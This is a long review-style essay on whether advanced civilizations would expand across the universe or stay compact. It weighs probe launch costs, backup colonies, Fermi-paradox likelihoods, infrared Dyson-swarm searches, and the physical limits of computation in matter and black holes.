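Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, writes that our descendants' behaviour at the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. So far, living things have coordinated only locally, within a body or a tribe, and have competed on larger scales. The futurist Robert Bradbury had earlier proposed that advanced life naturally loses the wish to spread. Hanson (2003) replied that no one could take over evolution in the long run without unified control over the universe.

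Expansion is easiest to control before anyone has left. A 15-tonne probe travelling at 80% of the speed of light has as much kinetic energy as the world's energy supply for eighteen months, so a society of modest means would notice the launch. Slow, small probes would be harder to detect. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, calculates that a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station produces in about half a day. To prevent all departures, a government would have to watch for launches of that size throughout its planetary system for as long as the system remained inhabited.

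A civilization might expand to prevent its own members or other civilizations from doing so first. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a dominant group could stop criminals, dissidents or religious groups from escaping by sending "police probes" to most of the universe ahead of them. Fear of other civilizations could have the same effect. Even if each civilization were happy to leave the universe empty, each would know that the others could seize it, and taking it first would remove that risk. The police probes could remain inconspicuous and use hardly any matter, but they would still be spread across billions of light years.

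Stable goals are a better defence against selection. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to protect its final goals from change, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones. The same reasoning applies to its copies. A machine civilization could store its goals with error correction and check every new copy. Its colonies would then have no variation for selection to act on, so Hanson's first condition would fail.

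But Bostrom's argument about resources applies best to a civilization united enough to prevent selection, because it has no rivals, can plan for billions of years, and can trust its own probes. To stay compact, such a civilization would need goals that it can satisfy at home or that rule out expansion, and it would need to keep both those goals and its unity indefinitely.

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) raises another objection, which doesn't depend on control. It suggests that intelligent civilizations can't sustain exponential growth, and that slower-growing ones may be just as intelligent and technically capable. If the fastest growers tend to collapse, selection won't favour them, but it would still favour civilizations that spread slowly over those that don't spread, unless slow expansion is dangerous too. Once colonies can support themselves, the collapse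 of one needn't cause others to collapse.

### Copies in many places

A single disaster could destroy a civilization that lives around one star. Armstrong and Sandberg mention supernovas and gamma-ray bursts as reasons to spread through a galaxy. They add that a war could still ruin a civilization confined to one galaxy, and that settlements would be safer from war in galaxies that cosmic expansion will soon carry out of reach.

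Suppose each settlement has a 1% chance of destruction in a million years, and disasters strike independently. The chance of losing two settlements in the same period is one in ten thousand, and the chance of losing three is one in a million. If the survivors always replace lost settlements, a group of three has about a 1% chance of dying out in ten billion years. Nearly all the protection comes from the first few settlements, so the argument supports settling a handful of star systems much better than it supports settling a billion galaxies.

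The weak premise is that the copies would fail independently. Distance protects well against an exploding star, but less well against a flaw that every copy shares or a destructive idea that travels by radio. To be safe from these, the copies would have to differ from one another and perhaps avoid contact, which would also make them harder to control.

Ivliev offers a simple test of whether a backup is worth having. Let $V$ be the value a civilization places on its survival and heritage, $p$ the probability per billion years that a local catastrophe would destroy it without a backup, and $c$ the cost of the backup programme as a share of its energy budget. The programme is rational if

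$$pV > c$$

Since $c$ is tiny, he concludes that a civilization has reason to refuse only if it faces no risk at all or doesn't value its long-term future.

The test assumes that the backup always works and never does harm. Let $r$ be the fraction of the risk that the backup removes, and $h$ the probability that the programme itself causes a catastrophe, for instance because a colony becomes a hostile rival. The condition is then roughly

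$$(rp - h)V > c$$

For illustrative values of 1% for $p$, 5% for $r$ and 0.1% for $h$, the left-hand side is negative, so the civilization should refuse the backup even if it is free. The backup is worth building only if the colonies remove more danger than they create, and nobody knows how to estimate that.

### The cost of settling other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg make the most detailed case that expansion would take few resources. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and to automate any task they can perform. They then design a programme for sending probes to every reachable galaxy.

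In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, the energy for expansion comes from the Sun. Machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They mine the planet, throw the material into space and turn it into solar collectors, which beam power back for more mining. Each batch takes five years to process and place in orbit, but the growth is exponential, and the machines use up Mercury in about 31 years. Together, the separate collectors form a cloud around the Sun called a Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the swarm converts a third of the Sun's light into useful power.

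Electromagnetic guns or lasers, working at 50% efficiency, then launch the probes. A probe needs rocket fuel only for stopping. If it has mass $m_0$ before braking and $m_1$ afterwards, it can shed a speed of

$$\Delta v = c \tanh\left( I \ln \frac{m_0}{m_1} \right)$$

where $c$ is now the speed of light and $I$ measures the rocket's performance: 0.567 for antimatter, 0.0843 for nuclear fusion and 0.0397 for nuclear fission. The payload is a self-copying machine of 30 grams. That sounds absurdly light, but the smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for making acorns. As an upper limit, Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes, from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that made very cautious assumptions.

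| Braking rocket | Probe mass | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies reached | Probes launched | Total launch energy | Time to collect it | Time with a 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 t | 50% | 116 million | 231 million | $1.1 \times 10^{29}$ J | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 t | 80% | 762 million | 1.5 billion | $1.4 \times 10^{30}$ J | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
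| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | $5.3 \times 10^{29}$ J | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | $9.0 \times 10^{28}$ J | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The last row is for distant galaxies, where probes would need no fuel to slow down because the expansion of the universe would slow them. The paper's title comes from the fusion row. On arrival, each payload would build its own swarm and launch probes at the stars of its new galaxy, so two or three generations of probes could reach nearly every accessible star.

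The payload's mass matters little, since even a 500-tonne payload would only raise the time needed to supply the launch energy from hours to thousands of years. Armstrong and Sandberg regard rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as their most vulnerable assumptions, and the results depend exponentially on both. If fission engines turned half as much of their fuel into energy, a probe launched at 50% of light speed would have to weigh nearly 10,000 tonnes instead of about 31. The swarm could still supply the launch energy in less than a week.

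Dust is the more serious problem. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with roughly the energy of a grenade. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, each probe folds to a cross-section of one square centimetre for the cruise, and 40 are launched at every galaxy. They expect about one in 31 to survive the longest trips. If there were ten times as much dangerous dust, by their formula each of the farthest galaxies would require more than 700 trillion probes.

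They also treat a journey between galaxies as a longer version of a journey between stars. Many of these journeys would take billions of years, and the machine would have to start working again at the end. They assume it can repair small amounts of damage, but nobody has built anything that comes close to testing this.

Slow travel between neighbouring stars avoids most of these difficulties. By the rocket equation above, a fission-powered probe moving at 1% of light speed needs a starting mass only 1.29 times its final mass. The argument that settling a galaxy would take few resources is therefore much stronger than the same argument for the universe, though both require machines that can copy themselves far from home.

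Low launch energy also weakens part of Hanson's argument. His frontier advances in many short hops, and selection can act in each generation. Armstrong and Sandberg's colonies are at most two or three generations from home, which leaves little time for values to drift towards speed above all else. Low launch energy also means that a lineage that wants to build rich cities as well as expand gives up very little speed. *Space races* cautions that the programme wasn't designed for maximum speed, and that competition within the expanding civilization might lead to different strategies.

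### When efficiency pays better

Hutter's reasoning implies that a society will acquire more matter or become more efficient, depending on which takes fewer resources. If so, it should stay in its home system for as long as improving efficiency gives a better return than interstellar travel. People who expect this to last note that nobody has filled Antarctica, although it is vastly easier to reach than another star, because other investments are more profitable.

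While efficiency grows quickly, it adds far more computation than expansion does. Suppose efficiency doubles every two years, and a probe takes 100 years to reach a star ten light years away and another 30 to build a swarm there. After those 130 years, the second star would double the civilization's energy supply, but efficiency at home would have doubled 65 times, multiplying the computation by more than $10^{19}$.

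Improving efficiency loses its advantage over acquiring matter once efficiency takes longer than about 130 years to double, which may happen soon by astronomical standards. At the assumed pace, a hundred doublings would take only 200 years and multiply efficiency by $10^{30}$. Some supporters of inward growth hope it can continue forever, because reversible computing has no minimum heat per logical step. If they are right, a civilization might never need a second star for its computing. If efficiency has a ceiling, as Hutter expects, or even improves slowly for a long time before reaching one, acquiring matter will add more computing than improving efficiency for most of a civilization's history.

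Hanson reached a similar conclusion about timing. In the two cases where he could prove a result, colonists with preferences shaped by selection launch no seeds until growth at home slows. The efficiency argument is therefore a good reason to expect a civilization to start expanding late, but not a good reason to expect it never to expand.

It also treats investments in efficiency and expansion as rivals, although expansion can require very little. A 10-kilogram probe traveling at 10% of light speed has about as much kinetic energy as humanity now uses in four minutes. A civilization could put nearly all its resources into efficiency and still launch many such probes.

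### A compact core with distant outposts

Ivliev, an independent researcher, expects a civilization to reach a threshold at which its machines can maintain and extend an industrial system beyond the home planet with little help from living beings. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this threshold. A civilization past it can concentrate most of its computing in an efficient core and send probes, archives and seed systems that need few resources to other stars.

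The outposts would observe living worlds, preserve scientific knowledge and genomes, and keep spare computing facilities in case the core failed. Ivliev accepts Sergey Popov's argument that rational AI would reject galactic expansion pursued for prestige or romance, but he considers a backup a different kind of project, one that doesn't require an empire. He describes Smart's transcension as at most "a partial pattern of resource allocation", since a civilization that turned inward could still spare a tiny fraction of its resources for insurance.

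Ivliev's example programme launches one probe a year for 10,000 years, enough to send one to each of the roughly 10,000 planetary systems within 100 light years. If each successful probe builds two or three more from local material, between a million and a billion outposts could exist after a few million years. Ivliev calls the process quiet because the outposts would be small, use little power and communicate rarely. The paper presents a hypothesis with rough estimates, and he says it contains no new physical mechanism or observation.

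Whether this policy counts as physical expansion depends on whether expansion is measured by the volume of space occupied or the amount of matter used. The outposts would be spread across an enormous volume but use negligible matter. A billion of them, at a thousand tonnes each, would weigh about as much as one asteroid ten kilometres across. Antarctica, which has research stations but no cities, is a better analogy for this policy than for staying at home.

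Keeping the outposts small is harder than launching them. An outpost that can build three probes can probably build three hundred, and one that exceeded its limit would start the kind of selection that Hanson describes. If each of a billion outposts had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 63%. Ivliev proposes local audits and built-in conditions for shutting an outpost down, and outposts that kept to their limits might contain a neighbour that didn't. But these safeguards would have to work for millions of years, many light years from any central authority. A civilization could avoid the danger by sending only archives that can't copy themselves, but these would offer less protection because nothing would replace them as they failed.

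## What the absence of visible civilizations shows

If expansion takes few resources and one determined lineage can start it, a civilization could have filled the Milky Way long ago. Vidal and colleagues calculate that a civilization travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. They also cite an estimate that three quarters of the stars in the galaxy's habitable zone are older than the Sun, which would have given other civilizations a long head start. Yet nobody has found alien machines in the solar system, or a galaxy that appears to have been rebuilt. Astronomers call this puzzle the Fermi paradox.

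Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 concluded from the absence of visible civilizations that humanity is alone. People who expect civilizations to stay compact conclude instead that others may exist but don't spread. Vidal and colleagues reject Hart and Tipler's conclusion because people have barely searched, even on Earth, where erosion and moving continents would probably have destroyed any artefacts more than about four million years old. That is a good answer to the claim that nobody has ever visited, but a weaker one to the claim that nobody has settled here, since settlers who wanted the planets' matter would presumably still be using it.

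### Comparing the likelihoods

Let $N$ be the average number of civilizations that are old enough and near enough for their expansion to show by now, and let $q$ be the chance that any one of them expands visibly. If they act independently, the chance of seeing nothing is roughly

$$P(\text{nothing}) = e^{-Nq}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that civilizations are either rare ($N = 0.01$) or common ($N = 100$), and visible expansion is either typical ($q = 1/2$) or exceptional ($q = 1/100$).

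| Chance of seeing nothing | Expansion typical | Expansion exceptional |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations rare | 99.5% | 99.99% |
| Civilizations common | 2 in $10^{22}$ | 37% |

Silence practically rules out civilizations that are both common and expansionist. But if civilizations are rare, both forecasts predict silence almost equally well, so it is almost no help in choosing between them. How far silence should move someone towards compactness therefore depends on how common they already thought civilizations were. The next table is for someone who initially gives expansion a 50% chance and treats that question as independent of how common civilizations are.

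| Common, before looking | Common, after seeing nothing | Expansion exceptional, after seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 51% |
| 50% | 16% | 58% |
| 90% | 62% | 81% |

Nobody has a reliable figure for the first column. "Rare" covers both the absence of life and species that destroy themselves before they can expand, because those species don't count towards $N$.

### Waste heat from whole galaxies

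Solar collectors at room temperature would give off waste heat at infrared wavelengths around 10 micrometres, so a galaxy full of them would look unusually dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. But dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, and the hot material around a giant black hole glows in the infrared too.

The fifth part of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, published by Olivia Curtis and colleagues in August 2026, includes a review of earlier work. A 2015 search in the same series examined about 100,000 galaxies observed by NASA's WISE satellite. Because of dust, it could rule out only civilizations using more than about 50 to 80% of their galaxy's starlight. In 2016, Brian Lacki looked for galaxies hidden entirely behind cold screens, only slightly warmer than the background radiation of the universe.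 He found none among roughly three million, but his result doesn't apply to partly covered galaxies.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set upper limits on the waste heat from 19,617 galaxies by treating all of each galaxy's mid-infrared light as possible waste heat. They conclude that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies could be giving off waste heat at 300 kelvin (about room temperature) equal to 21% or more of the Milky Way's starlight. That percentage is less secure than it looks, because they count only galaxies whose limit falls below the 21% threshold, and a galaxy that gave off that much heat would have a higher limit and be left out. By their figures, they ruled out that much waste heat in about 18,600 galaxies and left roughly 1,000 undecided, most of which presumably just contain a lot of dust.

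Curtis and colleagues studied only 129 galaxies, but modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each one using its brightness in 24 wavelength bands. They tested the method by adding artificial waste heat to the data and checking whether they could recover it. They could detect a civilization that used 4 or 5% of the starlight in an old, quiet galaxy, but a civilization in a spiral galaxy that was still forming stars had to use about 20%. They could explain the light from every galaxy without waste heat. They infer with 95% confidence that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies host civilizations using a quarter of the starlight.

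Black holes can still produce false signals with this method. A model of the galaxy M77 that allowed for waste heat assigned 18% of the starlight to alien collectors, although the galaxy's dusty, active black hole explains the glow. Leaving out the galaxy's centre lowered the figure to 10%, with a wide margin of error. Radio observations offer another check, because infrared and radio brightness normally rise together in galaxies and waste heat would add only to the infrared. Chen and Garrett (2021), in *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources*, used this check and considered two little-known sources potential hosts of Type III civilizations. An unusual ratio of infrared to radio brightness justifies further study of a source, but it is far from a detection.

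### Waste heat from single stars

Searches within the Milky Way could reveal a civilization that stayed around one star, if it used much of the star's light. *Project Hephaistos I* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2022) examined about 290 million stars within 16,000 light years and found that at most 0.08% could have swarms at 300 kelvin that block 90% of their light. That limit still allows more than 200,000 such stars, because young stars wrapped in dust look similar.

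*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), a stricter search, began with five million stars within about 1,000 light years. About 320,000 of them were detected at both of the longer WISE wavelengths. Of these, about 11,000 fit models of partial Dyson swarms, and further checks left seven candidates, labelled A to G, all small red stars. In their review, Vidal and colleagues still describe the seven as deserving further analysis.

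Newer observations have made that description out of date. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) report that earlier radio observations traced the infrared light of candidate G to a galaxy behind the star. They checked the other six, along with three later candidates (H, I and J), by comparing each star's position with that of its infrared glow and by searching deeper images for neighbouring objects. They found significant contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence of it for A, marginal evidence for E, F, H and J, and no sign of it for D and I.

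In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) observed stars D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. They found a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from each star in the sky, too close for WISE to separate the two. The extra infrared light came from the galaxies, and the stars showed no sign of it.

The original team expected few such coincidences because it estimated their number only among the stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. But some stars were in that group because a background galaxy had made them look bright. Applying the same odds to all five million stars gives about 60 coincidences instead of two or three. Zackrisson and colleagues caution that 60 isn't realistic either, since many of those galaxies would have failed other tests. D is a difficult case for future searches because comparing positions had not revealed any problem.

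### Smart's two predictions

*The transcension hypothesis* predicts that as each civilization matures, its stray radio, television and radar signals will reliably cease, followed later by the optical evidence of its planets and their atmospheres. It also predicts that living planets will be much scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where the oldest civilizations should have lived, than in the rest of the habitable zone.

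Astronomers cannot yet test the prediction that a civilization's signals fade, because they have not confirmed a civilization to observe. *The transcension hypothesis* allows no exceptions, so a single ancient civilization still leaking radio would refute it. A signal that stopped would be much weaker evidence for it, because extinction or a switch to cables could also end the signal.

Astronomers cannot yet check for the missing planets either. They know of more than 6,000 planets around other stars but have confirmed life on none of them. Vidal and colleagues describe the claimed sign of life on the planet K2-18b as highly speculative, since chemistry without life might also make the gas on which the claim is based. Even if surveys one day found fewer planets with life in the inner ring, supernovae could be the reason, because stars explode more often where they are more crowded.

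### Expansion that has not arrived yet

The silence is also compatible with rapid expansion. In 2021, Robin Hanson and three colleagues proposed the grabby-aliens model. In it, "grabby" or "loud" civilizations spread at a common speed, visibly change the regions they take over, and prevent new civilizations from arising there, while "quiet" ones do none of this.

The model tries to explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early. If intelligent life has to pass several very unlikely steps, its chance of having appeared grows as a power of the time available. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most intelligent life should appear long after today. Hanson and his colleagues argue that loud civilizations will eventually fill the universe, so a species like ours can arise only before they do.

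"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" models "loud" civilizations, which expand and visibly change the space they occupy. It assumes that the chance of one appearing rises as a power of time. The paper sets that power from the number of unlikely steps in the Earth's history, and the rate at which loud civilizations appear by assuming that humanity's date is typical of theirs. It estimates how fast they expand from our not seeing any. On this basis, loud civilizations already hold 40 to 50% of the universe, and humanity's descendants might meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

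It may seem odd that anyone could overlook half the universe, but fast expansion gives little warning. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilization that starts $D$ light years away and spreads at a fraction $v$ of light speed is visible for

$$D\left(\frac{1}{v} - 1\right) \text{ years}$$

before it arrives. From a billion light years away, that is nine billion years at a tenth of light speed but only about 110 million at nine tenths. In similar calculations for 81 scenarios, Olson found that whenever civilizations spread at nine tenths of light speed, the average number visible is below one, however far astronomers look. In nearly all the scenarios, they would have to search out to at least 250 million light years to expect even one. About half the galaxies in the sample of Huang and colleagues are closer than roughly 280 million light years, so finding nothing there is unsurprising.

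The absence of visible civilizations doesn't confirm the grabby-aliens model, because the model uses that absence to estimate how fast civilizations expand. The model also depends on the puzzle of why humans appeared so early, which is less of a puzzle if planets around small stars rarely produce intelligent life. But the model does show that expansion could be the usual behaviour of advanced civilizations even though we see none.

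### Why a few exceptions matter

Hanson's model can also be used to argue the exclusivity objection, which is that an explanation of the silence based on compact living has to cover nearly every civilization, because one exception could fill a galaxy. In the illustration above, compactness gained support because only one civilization in a hundred expanded. If one in ten does, the chance of silence with a hundred civilizations falls from 37% to about one in 22,000. The person who was undecided about expansion then stays at 50%, even after starting out 90% sure that civilizations were common, because the rarity of civilizations explains the silence and a widespread preference for staying home adds nothing to that explanation.

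For an even chance of silence among $N$ civilizations, the probability $q$ that each one expands must be below about $0.69/N$. With a thousand civilizations, that limit is about one in 1,400. Hanson and his colleagues assume that loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, and they reach a stricter limit. Fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations can turn loud if we are to expect that even one other quiet civilization has ever existed in the Milky Way.

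This is a serious problem for Ćirković, whose claim that advanced civilizations are "more likely" to stay compact allows for thousands of exceptions. Smart's claim that they "invariably" do so would explain the silence, but he has little evidence for it. A cause that affects every civilization might explain the silence even if a shared preference for compactness would not. For instance, if interstellar travel destroyed every probe, the civilizations' outcomes would no longer be independent, and none of them would spread to other stars.

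Defenders of compact civilizations reply that an efficient civilization would be hard to see. Ćirković therefore thinks the Kardashev scale misleads people who search for other civilizations. His compact civilizations could certainly escape notice. Curtis and colleagues estimate that an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a neighbouring galaxy, could confidently detect humanity only after it had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light years of the Sun. But the objection concerns the exceptions, the civilizations that do expand, so the reply helps only if those are hard to see as well.

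Some expanding civilizations could go undetected. Most of a galaxy's light comes from its brightest stars, so a civilization that enclosed only faint ones, which are more numerous and last longer, would barely dim it. Others might maintain only small, quiet outposts, or save their energy until the universe is colder. Efficiency alone would not hide a civilization, because one that gets twice as much computing from a star's light still gives off all that energy as heat. To stay hidden, it would have to use less power or release its heat at temperatures too low for the searches to detect. But if expansion can go undetected, the absence of visible civilizations is not evidence that they stay compact.

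### Forecasts and recommendations

The searches count against a nearby universe in which many civilizations use most of their galaxies' starlight, and they would count more heavily if astronomers could tell small amounts of waste heat apart from dust. They are much weaker evidence about what humanity or its machines will do. If no other civilization has become able to expand, the absence of visible ones doesn't show how civilizations behave once they can.

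The absence of visible civilizations also can't settle whether civilizations ought to expand. $N$ and $q$ count civilizations and their actions, but don't measure what those actions are worth. Even if astronomers learned that every old civilization had stayed around its own star, they wouldn't know whether that was wise or whether a stronger neighbour had forbidden anything else. Rarity would weaken one of Ćirković's moral objections, because settlers in an empty galaxy would have no other intelligent species to rob, but it wouldn't show that settling the galaxy was worth doing.

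## Limits on speed, memory and communication in a fixed amount of matter

Hutter expects inward growth to end at computronium. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, but physics gives a rough idea of what it could do. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd estimated the limits from three constants: the speed of light $c$, the gravitational constant $G$, and the reduced Planck constant $\hbar$ (about $1.05 \times 10^{-34}$ joule-seconds), which sets the scale of quantum effects. His example is a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop".

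### Energy limits speed

To flip a bit, a computer has to move from one physical state to another that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the first. Physicists call two such states orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system with little energy can't move quickly between orthogonal states.

1. A quantum state combines states of definite energy $E_0, E_1, E_2, \ldots$ in proportions $p_n$ that add up to 1. Measure every energy from the lowest that the system can have, so that none is negative. The average energy is then $E = \sum p_n E_n$.
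2. Each component turns like the hand of a clock, at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at time $t$ and the starting state is $S(t) = \sum p_n e^{-iE_n t/\hbar}$. It equals 1 at the start, when all the hands point the same way, and 0 when the two states are orthogonal.
3. For every $x \ge 0$, $\cos x \ge 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}(x + \sin x)$. Setting $x = E_n t/\hbar$ for each component and adding them up gives

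$$\mathrm{Re}\,S \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2Et}{\pi\hbar} + \frac{2}{\pi}\,\mathrm{Im}\,S$$

4. When $S = 0$, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so $0 \ge 1 - 2Et/\pi\hbar$. Therefore

$$t \ge \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E}$$

A system with average energy $E$ can thus make at most $2E/\pi\hbar$ such changes per second, or about $6 \times 10^{33}$ for each joule. A system that combines the energies 0 and $2E$ in equal parts reaches this rate by flipping back and forth between two states. A system that runs through a long sequence of different states can reach only half that rate, so Margolus and Levitin give $3 \times 10^{33}$ operations per second per joule.

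Lloyd applies the bound to each logic gate, a device that performs one operation. If a computer divides its energy among more gates, each gate works more slowly and the total rate stays at $2E/\pi\hbar$. One kilogram of matter has an energy of $mc^2$, or $9.0 \times 10^{16}$ joules, so the ultimate laptop can perform at most $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations per second.

The theorem is about changes of state, and applying it to operations requires further assumptions. *Quantum speed limits* (2017) points out that Lloyd's formula applies when an operation connects two orthogonal states. The choice of system also matters. In an example from *Complexity is Simple* (2017), $n$ bits flipping in parallel take $n$ times as long as the theorem's minimum for their combined energy.

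Jordan (2017) raises a more serious objection in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*. He describes theoretical systems whose computing speed grows without limit relative to their energy, and concludes that a cap on speed also requires limits on how densely a computer can pack information and how fast it can send signals. Both limits seem to hold in nature, so there is probably some cap, but $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ is better described as a well-motivated estimate than a proven maximum.

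Lloyd reports that simple quantum computers already reach the bound, flipping bits as fast as the energy of the flipping interaction allows. They are slower than the ultimate laptop because nearly all their energy remains in the mass of their particles and is not used for computing. The ultimate laptop would have to convert all its matter into energy and still control every bit, and nobody knows whether that is possible even in principle.

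### Energy and size limit memory

The Bekenstein bound limits the information $I$, in bits, that a region of radius $R$ and energy $E$ can hold:

$$I \le \frac{2\pi E R}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

*The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) explains why a small region with limited energy has a finite number of distinguishable states. The region's contents have a limited range of positions and motions, and quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from dividing that range into arbitrarily fine parts. The bound in bits is $2.58 \times 10^{43}$ times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres. A one-litre ball has a radius of 6.2 centimetres, so if its mass is one kilogram, it could hold at most $1.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits.

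Lloyd gets a far smaller number by calculating the largest entropy the kilogram could have in a litre. That entropy, in bits, is also the most information it could store, because both depend on the number of states available to it. He assumes that the whole mass becomes radiation, which would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin. Its entropy would be $2.1 \times 10^{31}$ bits. The Bekenstein bound is about 75 billion times larger.

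At 590 million kelvin, a memory in a one-litre box takes about $4 \times 10^{-15}$ joules per bit, whereas the Bekenstein bound would allow one bit for every $6 \times 10^{-26}$ joules. A memory made only of waves about as long as the box would need very little energy per bit, but a litre has room for just a few of them. The rest of the energy has to go into shorter waves, which carry more energy each. At this temperature, the typical wavelength is about $2.5 \times 10^{-11}$ metres, billions of times smaller than the box.

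Undiscovered particles would bring the laptop's memory little closer to the Bekenstein bound. By Lloyd's formula, 10,000 times as many kinds of low-mass particle would increase the memory only tenfold. Black holes do reach the bound, but one the size of the laptop would have seven times the mass of the Earth.

Solid matter could come fairly close to the thermal limit on memory. A kilogram contains about $10^{25}$ atomic nuclei, and if each stored one bit, the total would be about two million times smaller than the limit. Lloyd estimates that the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons would allow $10^{15}$ operations per bit per second, or $10^{40}$ per second for the whole kilogram. Sandberg gives the same top speed for molecular computers, because faster changes would involve more energy than chemical bonds can withstand.

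Denser matter wouldn't necessarily store more information per kilogram. Sandberg considers white dwarf matter, which is about a million times as dense as water, and suggests storing each bit as one of two carbon isotopes. A kilogram would fit into a cubic millimetre, so signals would cross it sooner, but it would contain about as many nuclei as a kilogram of ordinary carbon. The star's gravity holds this matter together, so a small piece on its own would fly apart.

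A large memory is also useless if the computer can't access its contents. Lloyd imagines a computer that reads its $10^{23}$ bits of memory one at a time, at $10^{12}$ bits per second. Reading the whole memory once would take more than 3,000 years, so a computer with that much memory would need an enormous number of parallel connections.

### How many doublings are left

How far present processors are from these limits depends on what counts as a processor and an operation. The table's figures for a fast AI chip are based on an assumed mass of one kilogram, including packaging, and an assumed speed of $10^{16}$ simple arithmetic operations per second. Each operation involves many single-bit changes, and 1,000 is a generous allowance for the low-precision arithmetic that such chips often use. The table also includes the laptop that Lloyd used for comparison in 2000, and Reilly and Lloyd's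 figure of $10^{21}$ operations per second for all the world's computers combined.

| Starting point | Operations per second | Doublings to ordinary-matter limit ($10^{40}$) | Doublings to ultimate laptop ($5.4 \times 10^{50}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop of 2000 | $10^{10}$ | 100 | 135 |
| AI chip, counting arithmetic operations | $10^{16}$ | 80 | 115 |
| AI chip, counting changes of single bits | $10^{19}$ | 70 | 105 |
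| All the world's computers | $10^{21}$ | 63 | 99 |

If the speed per kilogram doubled every two years, the chip would reach the ordinary-matter limit in 140 to 160 years and the ultimate limit in 210 to 230. Lloyd thought such growth was highly unlikely to continue that long, and he called Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, a law of human ingenuity rather than of nature. Reaching the ordinary-matter limit of $10^{40}$ would take extraordinary engineering with atoms. The last 36 doublings, up to the ultimate limit, would require programming something that resembles a thermonuclear explosion.

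These figures set an upper limit on $\eta$, Hutter's symbol for the number of operations per second per kilogram. If $\eta$ grew exponentially, it would reach this limit within a few centuries, though heat may stop its growth much earlier.

### Black holes as computers

Compressing a kilogram of matter into a black hole, where Smart expects civilizations to end, would reduce its memory without increasing its total speed. The speed limit depends only on energy, so it stays the same as the laptop shrinks. At a radius of $1.5 \times 10^{-27}$ metres, the laptop becomes a black hole. Lloyd calculates that it could then store $3.8 \times 10^{16}$ bits, about 4.8 petabytes, which a rack of hard disks can hold. The one-litre laptop could store more than 500 trillion times as much.

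In return, the black hole's parts can work together much more closely. In the one-litre version, a bit can flip about ten billion times while a signal crosses the machine. This suits parallel problems, which divide into parts that need little communication, such as searching a million books for a phrase. In the black hole, a signal can travel around the edge in about a fifth of the time a bit takes to flip. Every bit can influence every other bit between flips, so the machine is fully serial and suits problems in which each step depends on the one before.

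But the black hole would not last, because black holes lose mass as Hawking radiation, and small ones lose it fastest. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would last about $10^{-19}$ seconds, long enough for at most $10^{32}$ operations. A kilogram of ordinary matter working at its own limit would perform as many in ten nanoseconds. As it evaporated, the black hole would release about as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb.

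Larger masses change the comparison. Ng, in *Quantum Foam and Quantum Gravity Phenomenology*, derives that a black hole's memory grows with the square of its mass, while the rate at which each bit can flip is inversely proportional to the mass. Reilly and Lloyd add that the black hole's lifetime grows with the cube of its mass, so the total number of operations grows with the fourth power of the mass. The table compares two ways of using two kilograms, using Lloyd's estimate for the lifetime.

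| | Two black holes of 1 kg | One black hole of 2 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, in total | $1.1 \times 10^{51}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{51}$ |
| Memory, in total | $7.7 \times 10^{16}$ bits | $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ bits |
| Operations per second for each bit | $1.4 \times 10^{34}$ | $7 \times 10^{33}$ |
| Lifetime | $10^{-19}$ s | $8 \times 10^{-19}$ s |
| Operations over the lifetime, in total | about $10^{32}$ | about $9 \times 10^{32}$ |

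Pooling the matter doubles the memory and allows about eight times as many operations in total, but each bit works at half the speed. Ng finds that this trade-off applies to any serial computer, whatever its mass: the number of bits multiplied by the square of the clock rate can't exceed roughly $10^{86}$ per second squared. A serial computer at this limit must therefore halve its speed to quadruple its memory.

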